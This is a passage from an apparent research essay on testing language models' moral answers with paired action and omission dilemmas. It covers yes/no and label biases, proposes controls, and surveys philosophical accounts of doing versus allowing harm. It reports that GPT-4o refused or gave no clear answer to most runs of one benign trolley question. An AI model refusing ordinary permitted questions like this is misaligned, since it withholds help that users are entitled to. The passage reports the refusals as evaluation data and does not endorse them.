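The word term could still have two causes, because "no" is both a word and a rejection of what the question proposes. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no in some prompts, and the reverse in others. Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order gives eight prompts for each dilemma. Averaging over the letters and positions leaves any tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, whether that is approving or opposing, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

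Negative values in the table's first three columns are pulls towards "no" or, for position, towards the last option. Positive values in the last column are pulls towards the affirmative verdict.

| Configuration | Contrast with "yes" first | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
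| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a check that only compared its answers to the approve and oppose questions. But when the answers are labeled with neutral letters, or with other labels such as "1" and "2", it tends to affirm both questions. In a mirror pair, this tendency would produce double action or hide a preference for inaction.

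It is less clear that the pull affects ordinary yes/no questions. Since "yes" always affirms, an attachment of +0.42 should also raise the word term, which is close to zero. Huang thinks the yes/no contrast hides the attachment, but hiding it would require a pull of about the same size towards the word "no". The attachment may instead arise mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a code, in which case it would barely affect a yes/no benchmark.

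The result also depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that "yes" endorsed a different course of action in each version, much like asking whether someone leaves a call and then whether they stay on it. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered "no" almost every time, with contrasts of −0.96 and −0.94.

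Those questions are closer to the ones in a mirror pair, because both ask directly about a course of action. Two models that say "no" to nearly everything in this form could produce double inaction on almost any item. But on OMIT, Sonnet 4.5 answered (N,N) in only 18% of pairs. The two studies used different dilemmas and prompts, and may have used different reasoning settings. To find how much double inaction is genuine, evaluators would therefore have to measure the format effects on OMIT's own items, rather than subtract Huang's figures from OMIT's rates.

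### Action and omission versions of the same dilemma

Five of the dilemmas in the main analysis have both an action and an omission version. The story itself differs between the two, so a difference in stance could reflect a view about acting. The models gave ratings, which rules out a tendency to answer "no" as the cause.

In the published stances, averaged over all 23 configurations, support for the cost–benefit course in the assisted-suicide dilemma rises from +0.35 in the action version to +0.56 in the omission version. In a dilemma about an endowment, it rises from −0.41 to +0.17. Support rises in every configuration for both dilemmas. In the other three pairs, the averages differ by 0.06 or less. If the omission versions let the cost–benefit outcome come about without action, as their name suggests, the models favoured inaction in two of the five dilemmas.

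For the endowment dilemma, Huang also rewrote the omission version so that the protagonist has to sign a resolution. The average stance was +0.04, much closer to the omission version's average than to the action version's, so something other than the need to act probably explains most of the gap between those two versions. The assisted suicide result is better evidence that a preference for inaction can persist without a yes/no question, although one dilemma is not enough to show how common this is.

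### Answers in free text

A model that says "no" to both approving and opposing might be undecided. To check this, Huang had models state in their own words what they would do, without answer options. Two other models, from different families, then classified each response as favouring the cost–benefit course, favouring the rule or making no clear commitment. Both found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. Among the 22,471 responses both classified as committed, they never disagreed about which course the response favoured.

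Indecision therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the contradictory yes/no answers, although some prompts told the model that it had to decide, which may have led it to commit when it otherwise would not have. The stances in the free-text answers also followed the ratings closely across dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. However, the correlation could still be high if every free-text answer leaned further towards one course than the ratings did by the same small amount.

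### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Changing a question's main verb can change its meaning, and the resulting difference in answers can look like a format effect. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models with several versions of the trolley question. When the prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time. When it asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the figure was 99%.

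GPT-4o said "yes" in 14% of its answers and "no" in 17%, and in the other 69% it refused or gave no clear answer, so the low rate of "yes" does not mean that it usually recommended inaction. An evaluator who dropped the refusals and unclear answers would conclude that GPT-4o was almost evenly divided, while one who counted them as choices not to pull the lever would conclude that it favoured inaction in 86% of cases.

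Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the prompt's request for personal advice, which may trigger the model's safety training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answered "yes" every time when the prompt described the trolley case in full instead of naming it but otherwise kept the original wording. The refusals seem to occur only when the prompt both asks for advice and names a famous problem without describing it.

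Himmelreich treats the rewordings as equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Someone who thinks the bystander may either divert the trolley or leave it alone can say "yes" to the question about permissibility and "no" to the question about what they should do. GPT-4o's answers are not good evidence of this view, since it rarely said "no" to either question.

Whether a question asks about permission or obligation matters for scoring mirror pairs. Suppose a respondent thinks that a patient may reasonably have an operation or go without it. Asked whether it is permissible to arrange the operation, and then whether it is permissible to cancel one already scheduled, they should answer "yes" both times. If the questions instead ask whether they are obliged to do these things, they should answer "no" both times. The same view is therefore scored as action twice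 under the first wording and inaction twice under the second, though neither pair of answers is inconsistent.

Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question in 30% of trials on 5 March 2026 but in 14% on 14 March, though the prompt and model version were the same. An evaluator who collects the two frames of a mirror pair on different days could mistake such a change for an effect of the default.

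### A pull towards "no" or towards disagreement

Other evidence for a pull towards "no" comes from outside ethics. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements. Five models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. A neutral version of each question offered two options, while other versions turned the first option into a yes/no question or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with it. In English, models chose the second option between 31% and 203% more often in the yes/no version, where choosing it meant answering "no", than in the neutral version. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

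The published counts do not fully support that conclusion. When the question is "do you disagree that this clause is valid?", answering "no" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. But Braun compares the number of "no" answers to this question with the number of times the models chose the second option in the neutral version.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly is a better test. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of the two questions for each of the 3,394 English items, giving 3,394 "no" answers. GPT-4o gave slightly more, 3,453. The other four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, so they leaned towards "yes". All five chose the second option more often under both questions than in the neutral version, so the shift looks more like a tendency to reject the statement than an attachment to the word "no". An evaluator can use a mirror pair to distinguish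 these two explanations only by varying the question as well as the default.

### Option labels

Replacing "yes" and "no" with labelled options does not solve the problem by itself. Oh and Demberg repeated a study based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes either continues ahead or swerves. The study estimated a model's preferences on nine dimensions, including action against inaction. Changing the case labels from numbers to letters reversed almost all of the estimated preferences of LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small older model. With letters, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

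Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios spread the attributes unevenly across the labels, so a preference for a label can be mistaken for a moral preference. If swerving appeared under "(B)" more often than continuing did, a model that always chose "(B)" would seem to favour intervention. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions. Newer models may be less sensitive to labels, but balancing takes little effort and spares the evaluator from having to assume this.

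### Controls for a mirror-pair test

Before interpreting double inaction as a moral stance, an evaluator needs to show that the model still chooses inaction when "no" is not the answer that means inaction. She can vary the question as in the roommate example and list the answer words in both orders, which gives four versions of each frame.

| Question | Order of options | Always says "no" | Always picks the last option | Always chooses inaction |
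|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you act? | Yes, no | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |
| Do you act? | No, yes | Inaction | Action | Inaction |
| Do you leave things as they are? | Yes, no | Action | Action | Inaction |
| Do you leave things as they are? | No, yes | Action | Inaction | Inaction |

The first row is the usual form, and all three respondents answer it the same way. Across the four forms, the first two respondents choose inaction half the time and the third always chooses it. A respondent who rejects every proposal would also choose inaction half the time, so an evaluator who only wants to measure inaction does not need to separate saying "no" from rejecting the proposal. She should use several wordings, because Luna's results changed depending on how Huang reversed the question.

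Balancing the forms does not reveal the view of a model that answers "no" to every question. Free-text answers or ratings of both courses are more informative for such a model. If the evaluator uses labelled options, each label should stand for inaction equally often.

The main verb should be the same in both frames, and the model should be able to reply that either course is acceptable. The evaluator should count refusals and unclear answers separately, collect answers to both frames at the same time, and repeat some prompts unchanged. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, two Claude models gave the same answer at least 97% of the time, but Luna did so only 86% of the time. With a model as variable as Luna, some verdicts in a mirror pair would change by chance.

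If double inaction persists under these controls, the answer format no longer plausibly explains it. The model may still be cautious about intervening in general, rather than reluctant to do harm. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs cases in which acting harms nobody or doing nothing counts as doing harm.

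## What separates doing harm from allowing it

To judge whether a model that answers "no" twice could be refusing to do harm, an evaluator must know which actions in the scenario would do harm and which omissions would merely allow it. Philosophers agree about the simplest cases, for example that holding a swimmer under water does harm and that failing to rescue a drowning swimmer allows it. They disagree about cases in which someone cancels, unplugs or fails to call off something already under way, and many mirror pairs involve such cases.

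### Four accounts of a rolling boulder

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, describes four cases that bring out the disagreement. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. Victor is trapped and cannot avoid a boulder. In the first case, the boulder is at rest and blocks Bob's only route, so he pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he doesn't because he would then reach the hospital too late. In the other two cases, a car is already parked in the boulder's path, and Bob drives it away to get to the hospital. The car is Bob's in one case and Victor's in the other.

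Philippa Foot classifies such cases by the agent's relation to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent can initiate the sequence, sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier, or forbear to prevent it. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it. Bob therefore does harm when he pushes the boulder. He allows harm when he declines to block it or when he drives either car away, because driving the car away only removes a barrier. Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, calls Foot's account promising but incomplete because it does not explain what makes something part of the sequence.

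Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticises Foot and starts from the difference between action and inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to prevent it. Driving a car away is an action, so Bob does harm whoever owns the car. For Quinn, the action may also be that of an object that serves the agent's purposes. Suppose a man on a train is going to rescue some drowning people and sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but lets it run because he wants it to get him there. Quinn thinks this man kills the person on the track. If he had let the train run for some other reason, and would not have minded somebody else stopping it, he would only have let the person die.

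Jonathan Bennett replaces the distinction between doing and allowing with one based on counting the ways an agent could have moved at the time. The fact about the agent's behaviour that explains the harm is negative, such as that he did not move the car, if most of those movements would have led to the harm, and positive if most would not have. Bob's relation to Victor's death is positive when he pushes the boulder, because few of his possible movements would push it. It is negative when he declines to put his car in the boulder's path, because few of his possible movements would put it there. It is positive when he drives away a car already parked in the path, because few of his possible movements would remove it.

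On Woollard's account, an agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows it if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition. If Bob removes his own car, he stops his property from protecting Victor, which amounts to refusing to help. But if the car is Victor's, removing it takes away protection that Victor had provided for himself. Woollard counts the loss of that protection as part of the sequence, so Bob does harm even though he makes the same movement.

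| What Bob does | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the boulder | Doing | Doing | Positive | Doing |
| Does not block the boulder | Allowing | Allowing | Negative | Allowing |
| Drives his own car out of its path | Allowing | Doing | Positive | Allowing |
| Drives Victor's car out of its path | Allowing | Doing | Positive | Doing |

Quinn and Bennett agree on all four cases but disagree about people who keep still. In one of Quinn's counterexamples, unless Henry moves, dust will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that will kill Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Bennett has to class Henry's stillness as positive, although Henry seems only to let Bill die. In another, any movement will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion, so Bennett has to class waving an arm as negative, although it looks like killing.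 Bennett himself gives a counterexample to the idea that keeping still is always allowing. An agent finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. Most people would say that he kills her if he stays where he is.

Woollard's account seems to classify some shootings as merely allowing harm. In many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a catch that holds back a spring. A gunman who owns his gun also owns the catch, so he seems only to remove a barrier of his own. Woollard replies that the catch is more than a barrier, because the spring would not be under pressure without it. She amends her account so that removing one's own barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier is part of the threat.

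### A person's say over body and life

Classifying an act as doing or allowing harm leaves open whether the difference matters morally. Quinn argues that it does, starting from a morality that is neutral between killing and letting die, in which anyone may injure or kill a person whenever others would gain more than he would lose. When he would lose more than they would gain, harming him is wrong, but his refusal plays no part in making it wrong, because the gains and losses would have been the same if he had said nothing. Quinn concludes that the person's body would then seem "to belong to the human community". For it to be his own, his say over what happens to it must sometimes override the greater needs of others.

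Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that people need some strong rights, not that these must be rights against doing harm. A morality could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard answers with an account of what it means for something to belong to someone. If a car is mine, other people may not take or damage it whenever that would be useful, and I do not have to let them use it whenever they need it more than I do. Woollard describes both as protection against imposition, the first by other people's actions and the second by their needs. Applied to bodies, the first protection is a constraint against doing harm and the second is a permission to allow it. Victor's body would be at Bob's disposal if Bob were allowed to push the boulder to save his own life, and Bob's body would be at Victor's disposal if Bob were required to block the boulder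 at the cost of his life.

This also explains why Woollard does not extend a person's authority to cover harm that others merely allow. If nobody were permitted to let harm come to my body, everyone else would have to use their bodies to protect mine, and I would have to use mine to protect theirs. Neither protection is absolute. For example, I may have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if it damages my car. Woollard admits that someone who denies that people's bodies belong to them in this sense can reject the conclusion, though she thinks few would want to.

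The permission to allow harm also limits what morality can demand. Peter Singer proposed that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. In *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, Arneson recalls the comparison behind this principle, between a child drowning in a pond and millions of poor people in distant countries. Since there is always another person to help, the principle could require a well-off person to give up most of their time and money. A cap on the sacrifice morality may require would avoid this result, but a cap that applied equally to doing and allowing harm would let Bob push the boulder, because he would also die if he didn't push it. A theory needs something like the doing/allowing distinction to forbid the push while permitting Bob to leave the rolling boulder alone.

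Some of this may not carry over to a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frances Kamm argues that reasons based on the victim's status apply equally when a self-driving car does the harm, while reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not. On Woollard's account, Victor's claim not to be hit would be the same whether a person or a machine steered, but a machine might have no life or belongings for the permission to protect. The OMIT items avoid this problem by casting the model as a person in the story.

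### The bathtub and the two children

Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, holds that letting someone die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument for this compares two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels judges the two men equally bad, although only Smith kills. He infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a typical killing is worse, it is worse for some other reason.

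Some critics reject the comparison between Smith and Jones. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, while Smith could not merely let him die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and decides to kill him anyway. This seems worse than what Smith or Jones did. Kamm imagines that killing the man responsible could revive the child. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. Her test is only as convincing as that intuition, which fewer people share than the intuition it is meant to correct.

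Quinn can grant that Smith and Jones are equally bad, because he takes the distinction between doing and allowing harm to concern how much justification an act needs. Police officers need less justification than other people to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. Similarly, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing him, but no better when there is no justification, as in the cases of Smith and Jones.

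Shelly Kagan, a leading critic of the distinction, objects that this inference depends on assuming that a factor which matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases that is otherwise alike. That would be true if each factor added a fixed amount to the moral status of an act. But factors might instead be multiplied, in which case changing one would make no difference whenever another was zero. The distinction might therefore matter in the boulder case but not in the bathtub case, and neither case can show that it always or never matters. A model that treats acts and omissions alike in one dilemma and differently in another is not inconsistent for that reason alone.

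Michael Tooley defends a symmetry principle in works including *An Irrelevant Consideration* (1994). Suppose one action would start a causal process, another would stop it before it reached its outcome, and nothing about the process matters morally except that outcome. Under the principle, starting the process is then morally equivalent to deliberately not stopping it, given the same motives. In a mirror pair, this makes "yes" in the action frame equivalent to "no" in the omission frame, so outcome invariance follows whenever one outcome is better than the other.

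Tooley imagines a machine with two children inside. If someone presses a button, John dies and Mary survives, and if nobody presses it, Mary dies and John survives. Tooley would toss a coin, and thinks that otherwise it makes no difference whether one presses the button. Kamm describes a trolley with five people on each track and concludes instead that the bystander must leave the switch alone. The two examples have nearly the same structure, so a reader who agrees with both verdicts needs to explain why they differ. On either view, refraining in both frames of a mirror pair is not wrong. Kamm requires refraining, and Tooley considers the outcomes equal, so leaving the default in place makes the result no worse.

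### What critics say about the distinction itself

Bennett argues that doing and allowing differ only in how many of an agent's possible movements would have led to the harm. If so, it is hard to see why the difference should matter morally. He explains why killing usually seems worse than letting die by how difficult the harm was to avoid. A harm that most movements would have avoided was probably easier to avoid than one that few would have, and it is worse to bring about a harm one could easily have avoided. Where the difficulty is equal, Bennett sees no moral difference between doing and allowing.

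Woollard replies that the count matters because it measures freedom. A duty to save Victor requires Bob to put his car in one particular place, while a duty not to push the boulder leaves him free to do almost anything else. This answer works well for ordinary cases but less well for the motion detector, where a duty not to kill Bill requires Henry to hold completely still.

Kagan also argues, more generally, that no account of the distinction both matches our intuitions and draws a line that matters morally. One natural proposal is that an agent allows a harm if it would have happened had he never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who then starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat, but the king still only lets him die. Each repair Kagan considers either fails in some other case or removes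 the distinction altogether. Quinn and Woollard can both be read as trying to meet this challenge, though they draw the line in different places, as the parked cars show.

*Living High and Letting Die* (Unger, 1996) questions the intuitions themselves. People tend to condemn someone who ignores an injured stranger at the roadside and excuse someone who throws away a charity's appeal. Unger examines features that might explain the difference, such as physical distance, the number of others who could help, and whether the need is an emergency or long-standing. He argues that these features influence our reactions without justifying them. His argument is a good reason to distrust the excuses people make about distant need, but it has less force against the boulder cases, where the danger is near and urgent whatever Bob's relation to it.

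Philosophers who analyse the distinction sympathetically can still doubt how much it matters. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, sets out to identify how we tell killing from letting die when someone removes life support. But he finds it hard to believe that how an agent acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that would otherwise be lost. Quinn would weigh the extra life against the victim's authority over his own life, rather than against how the agent acts. The two sides remain divided mainly over whether this authority can outweigh a life.

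### Ventilators and other barriers

Many people think that a doctor who switches off a ventilator lets the patient die of the illness, just as a doctor who never connects the patient does. If they are right, the difference between doing and allowing harm isn't simply whether someone moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which a doctor disconnects one patient from a respirator to save five others, and this too seems to be allowing harm. But if an enemy of the patient had flicked the same switch, the enemy would have killed the patient.

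McMahan argues that withdrawing a barrier against harm merely allows the harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs more from the agent or has not yet begun to work. For example, a client learns that an accountant has misunderstood instructions and is about to sign away 10% of the client's income to save the people of an impoverished village. The client telephones to stop the payment. The call is an action, but the client is only refusing to give aid, because the money is the client's and has not yet been sent. By contrast, a man who removes a firefighter's net from under someone who has already jumped does harm, because he did not provide the net.

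Woollard thinks the distinction here depends on who owns the resource being withdrawn. Suppose the interest on my savings has fed the village every month for a year. The aid is already working and needs no further action from me, but if I take my savings out, I still only stop helping, though I may owe the villagers some notice. If the savings were theirs, I would be doing them harm. She borrows another case from McMahan, in which a sick man grabs a wallet to pay for an operation, and the owner chases him and takes it back. The man is disfigured because he doesn't get the operation. Although the owner acted, he merely allowed this to happen.

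Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, propose that an agent lets something happen only if it would have happened without any decision on his part. On this test, switching off a ventilator causes death whoever owns the machine, and a mother who starves her baby lets it die. They suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals of aid "letting die" because he already thinks they are permissible. If so, he cannot explain why they are permissible by saying that they only let someone die. In experiments, people's moral judgments do seem to affect whether they describe conduct as doing or allowing.

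Persson and Savulescu discuss Tony Bland, an English patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords authorised doctors to remove his feeding tube and treated the removal as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu accept that description for a decision not to replace an empty bag of nutrition, but they think that removing the tube caused his death. They do not conclude that the doctors acted wrongly, because they deny that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die. They object that the court's description let it avoid explaining how this case differed from active euthanasia.

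Woollard accepts that her classification depends on who is entitled to what. She thinks it should, because whether someone intrudes on me depends on what is mine. This does not make the account circular in the way Persson and Savulescu fear, because people can act wrongly with their own property. Someone who stops a payment they have promised to make is withholding their own money. Woollard's account would class this as allowing any harm that follows, but it may still be wrong.

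Other philosophers treat removing a barrier as a separate category. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm, and argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. An evaluator therefore cannot know in advance how a deontologist would judge an item in which someone cancels or unplugs something, because the verdict depends on which account the deontologist holds and on details of ownership that short prompts often leave out.

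### Letting one's own earlier act run on

An agent can also do nothing to stop something she started. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, she poisoned a teapot this morning, and one person will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she allows the poisoning to become a killing, though she does not kill him by staying silent.

Jason Hanna argues that failing to prevent harm one has set in motion is worse than merely allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. Suppose that a woman has poisoned someone's tea and can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning. Normally she should save the five, but here it seems that she must warn the one. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the poisoned tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man. If letting them drink were as bad as killing five people, she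 should drive over him, just as someone who had to kill either five people or one should kill the one. But it seems wrong for her to do so.

Defenders of the distinction have found this middle position hard to explain. According to Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna argues that arguments meant to separate it from merely allowing harm tend to make it equivalent to doing harm, while those meant to separate it from doing harm tend to make it equivalent to merely allowing harm. Still, if the agent can undo her earlier act with little sacrifice and without hurting anyone, the doing/allowing distinction does not excuse her for failing to do so.

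### Mirror pairs with and without the contrast

The default trajectory does not settle who is doing harm. In an example from Howard-Snyder, an SS officer called Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, a colleague would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, even though the prisoner would have died by default.

Two of the boulder cases show that the default can also be reversed without turning an allowing into a doing. In one, Bob's car is out of the boulder's path and he can drive it in. In the other, the car is already in the path and he can drive it out. In both cases, either Victor dies and Bob reaches the hospital, or Bob dies and Victor lives. The defaults are opposite, so the cases form a mirror pair. On Woollard's account, Bob merely allows Victor's death whether he leaves the car out or drives it away, and he may save himself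 both times, so her answers are outcome-consistent. Quinn could forbid Bob to drive the car away and still permit him to leave it out.

The debt item in OMIT has the same structure. Never starting the repayment and cancelling the scheduled transfer both leave the relative without the money and break the agent's promise to repay it. As with the impoverished village, the agent who cancels stops their own payment before it goes out, so McMahan and Woollard would put cancelling in the same class as never paying. The agent owes the money in both frames, so if the debt means that the money already belongs to the relative in a moral sense, the classification of both answers would change together.

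On these two accounts, the debt item reverses the default without changing whether the agent does or allows harm. Quinn and Bennett would see more of a difference, since cancelling takes an action. They could defend an agent who keeps the money in one frame and lets the payment go through in the other only if the agent's hardship were serious enough to justify not paying but not serious enough to justify cancelling. The promise gives the same reason to pay in both frames, so it does not help justify the different choices. Among the answers that Lee and colleagues score as omission bias, inaction in both frames of an item like this is one of the hardest to defend on deontological grounds.

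An agent's own earlier act can also threaten somebody else. In another OMIT item, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. In the action frame, the doctor must decide whether to report the colleague, and in the omission frame, whether to withdraw a report that will otherwise go ahead. Suppose she prepared that report herself. If reporting the colleague would wrong the patients, she should not report him, but she also has a strong reason to withdraw her report, just as the poisoner has a strong reason to give a warning. If reporting is right, she should report him in the action frame and let the report go ahead in the omission frame. Either way, her answers should be outcome-consistent. Double inaction is easier to defend if someone else prepared the report, because by not withdrawing it she would only allow what that person does.

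The injured-deer item does involve another person, but it is less clear that killing the deer harms it. Woollard notes that we naturally say Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although an executioner swung the axe, because he was obeying Elizabeth's order. Likewise, a driver who tells the waiting friend to go ahead is more closely involved in the deer's death than one who leaves the decision to the friend. Anyone who thinks that killing the deer harms it can therefore find a contrast between the frames.

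Most people, however, would see the deer's suffering as the greater harm, and on this view the doing/allowing distinction supports euthanasia in both frames. The driver hit the deer, so leaving it in pain lets the effects of the driver's own act continue. Stopping the friend would block help that someone else is about to give, which McMahan would class as doing harm.

The five set-ups that OMIT allows can be compared on the assumption that the event in question would harm someone other than the agent.

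| Who has set the event in motion in the omission frame | What the agent does by answering "no" | Merely allowing harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, by scheduling or preparing it | Lets their own earlier act run on | No, if Hanna is right |
| A friend or colleague | Leaves another person to act | Yes |
| An institution | Lets a process continue | Yes, unless the agent acts for the institution |
| A third party who is about to pass on a message | Leaves the disclosure to someone else | Yes |
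| A predecessor in the agent's job | Leaves an inherited arrangement in place | Disputable, because the agent has taken over the role |

A "yes" in the last column is not enough to justify double inaction, because people often have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so easily. If a colleague is about to ruin someone's reputation with a lie and the agent could stop him by speaking up, the agent should not tell the lie himself and should stop the colleague from telling it. Those answers are (N,Y), which is consistent with the doing/allowing distinction.

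The distinction supports double inaction only when there is also some reason not to stop the event. In the reversed trolley case, stopping the trolley would kill five people. The reason is weaker when the event would harm one person for the benefit of several others. Someone may think it wrong to start such an event, yet also think they need not stop someone else from carrying it out, because stopping it would deprive the others of the benefit. The debt item includes no such reason against stopping the event.

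Ownership can matter even where all these conditions seem to hold. Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether to move a ventilator from one patient to another who is more likely to survive. In the action frame, the agent, who works for the hospital, can order the transfer. In the omission frame, the committee has ordered it and the agent can call it off. If the ventilator belongs to the hospital, McMahan and Woollard could say that the hospital is withdrawing its own aid. If the first patient brought the machine from home, taking it away would do him harm, and a deontologist would have a much stronger reason to refuse to order the transfer. The defaults, the yes/no questions and the number of survivors would be the same whoever owned the ventilator.

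## Whether scoring double inaction as an error presupposes consequentialism

An evaluator who scores (N,N) as an error must assume outcome invariance, the requirement that a verdict favour the same outcome whichever outcome is the default. A deontologist may suspect that this assumption presupposes consequentialism. Whether she is right depends on which moral views the assumption rules out.

### A weight against doing harm

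Let *D* be the amount by which intervening in the action frame improves the outcome. Intervening in the omission frame exchanges the same two outcomes in the opposite direction, so it gains −*D*. Someone who accepts the doing/allowing distinction also objects to the harm that the intervention itself would do. Let *kA* be the weight of that objection in the action frame, over and above the harm's place in the outcome, and let *kB* be its weight in the omission frame. She should intervene only if the gain is greater than the weight:

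action frame: "yes" if *D* > *kA*

omission frame: "yes" if −*D* > *kB*.

She answers "no" both times when neither condition holds, which is when

−*kB* ≤ *D* ≤ *kA*.

If both weights are zero, this range shrinks to the single point *D* = 0, where the outcomes are equally good. If either weight is positive, (N,N) is the right pair of answers by her own standards in a range of cases.

In the reversed trolley, diverting the trolley in the action frame saves five people and kills one, so *D* = 4 lives. With weights of zero, the bystander diverts the trolley in the action frame, because 4 is greater than 0, and leaves it alone in the omission frame, because −4 is not, so her answers are (Y,N). Now suppose *kA* = 10, meaning she would kill one person only for a net gain of more than ten lives. She refuses to divert the trolley, because 4 is less than 10. She also refuses to send it back towards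 the five, whatever the value of *kB*, because that would mean a net loss of four lives even before she counts any objection to killing. Her answers are now (N,N).

This bystander has applied one rule with the same weights in both frames, but an evaluator using OMIT's scoring would still record omission bias. Outcome invariance therefore excludes a coherent deontological view, and it excludes milder views too. A bystander with *kA* = 2 diverts the trolley to save five but not to save two, where the net gain is only one life. She would be outcome-consistent on the first item and not on the second, even though her principles did not change.

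Derek Parfit would have set *kA* at zero for cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the bystander case to argue that a threat's direction gives nobody a reason not to redirect it. Kamm replies with a case that has five people on each track, so *D* = 0. If not harming had no priority over helping, she argues, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley or not. If Kamm is right that the bystander must not turn it, *kA* is greater than zero, and anyone who also permits diverting the trolley from five people to one must set *kA* below 4.

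Some deontologists would object to placing a person's right not to be killed on the same scale as the number of lives saved. A right that no number of lives could outweigh corresponds to an infinite *kA*, and someone who believes in such a right would answer (N,N) however many people were on the main track.

### Reluctance that has nothing to do with harm

A respondent with no view about doing harm can give the same answers. We can model this respondent by replacing both weights with a general pull towards inaction of size *m*, as in the threshold model used earlier to explain why contested items produce more double inaction. With *m* = 10, the respondent refuses to divert the trolley and refuses to send it back, just as the deontologist does.

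Raising the stakes does not distinguish the two. Suppose an evaluator keeps one person on the side track and adds people to the main track. The deontologist with *kA* = 10 and the respondent with a pull of 10 both first divert the trolley when twelve people are on the main track, because the net gain is then eleven lives. The experiment measures how large the gain must be before a respondent acts, but not why it must be that large. The evaluator also has to keep the number of people on the side track fixed, since an objection to killing may grow with the number killed.

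A better check is to remove the harm. If the side track is empty, diverting the trolley saves five people and kills nobody. The objection to doing harm no longer applies, so the deontologist diverts the trolley. The respondent with a general pull of 10 still refuses and lets five people die. The evaluator also needs to swap what "yes" and "no" mean in the question, because *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports a bias towards "no". The table gives the answers of four respondents in the action frame, with five people in danger.

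| Respondent | Divert the trolley towards the one? | Leave the trolley alone, with the one on the side track? | Divert the trolley onto an empty track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares outcomes only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives killing a weight of 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a pull of 10 towards inaction | No | Yes | No |
| Always says "no" | No | No | No |

A model may well have both an objection to killing and a general reluctance to act. If the two simply add up, an evaluator can estimate each by raising the number of people in danger, once with an empty side track and once with one person on it. Suppose a model first diverts the trolley onto the empty track when four people are in danger, and first diverts it onto the one person when twelve are. The general reluctance is then between 3 and 4 lives. The total is between 10 and 11 after subtracting the person killed, so the objection to killing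 accounts for between 6 and 8. Kagan's point that moral factors may multiply is a reason not to trust this subtraction too far.

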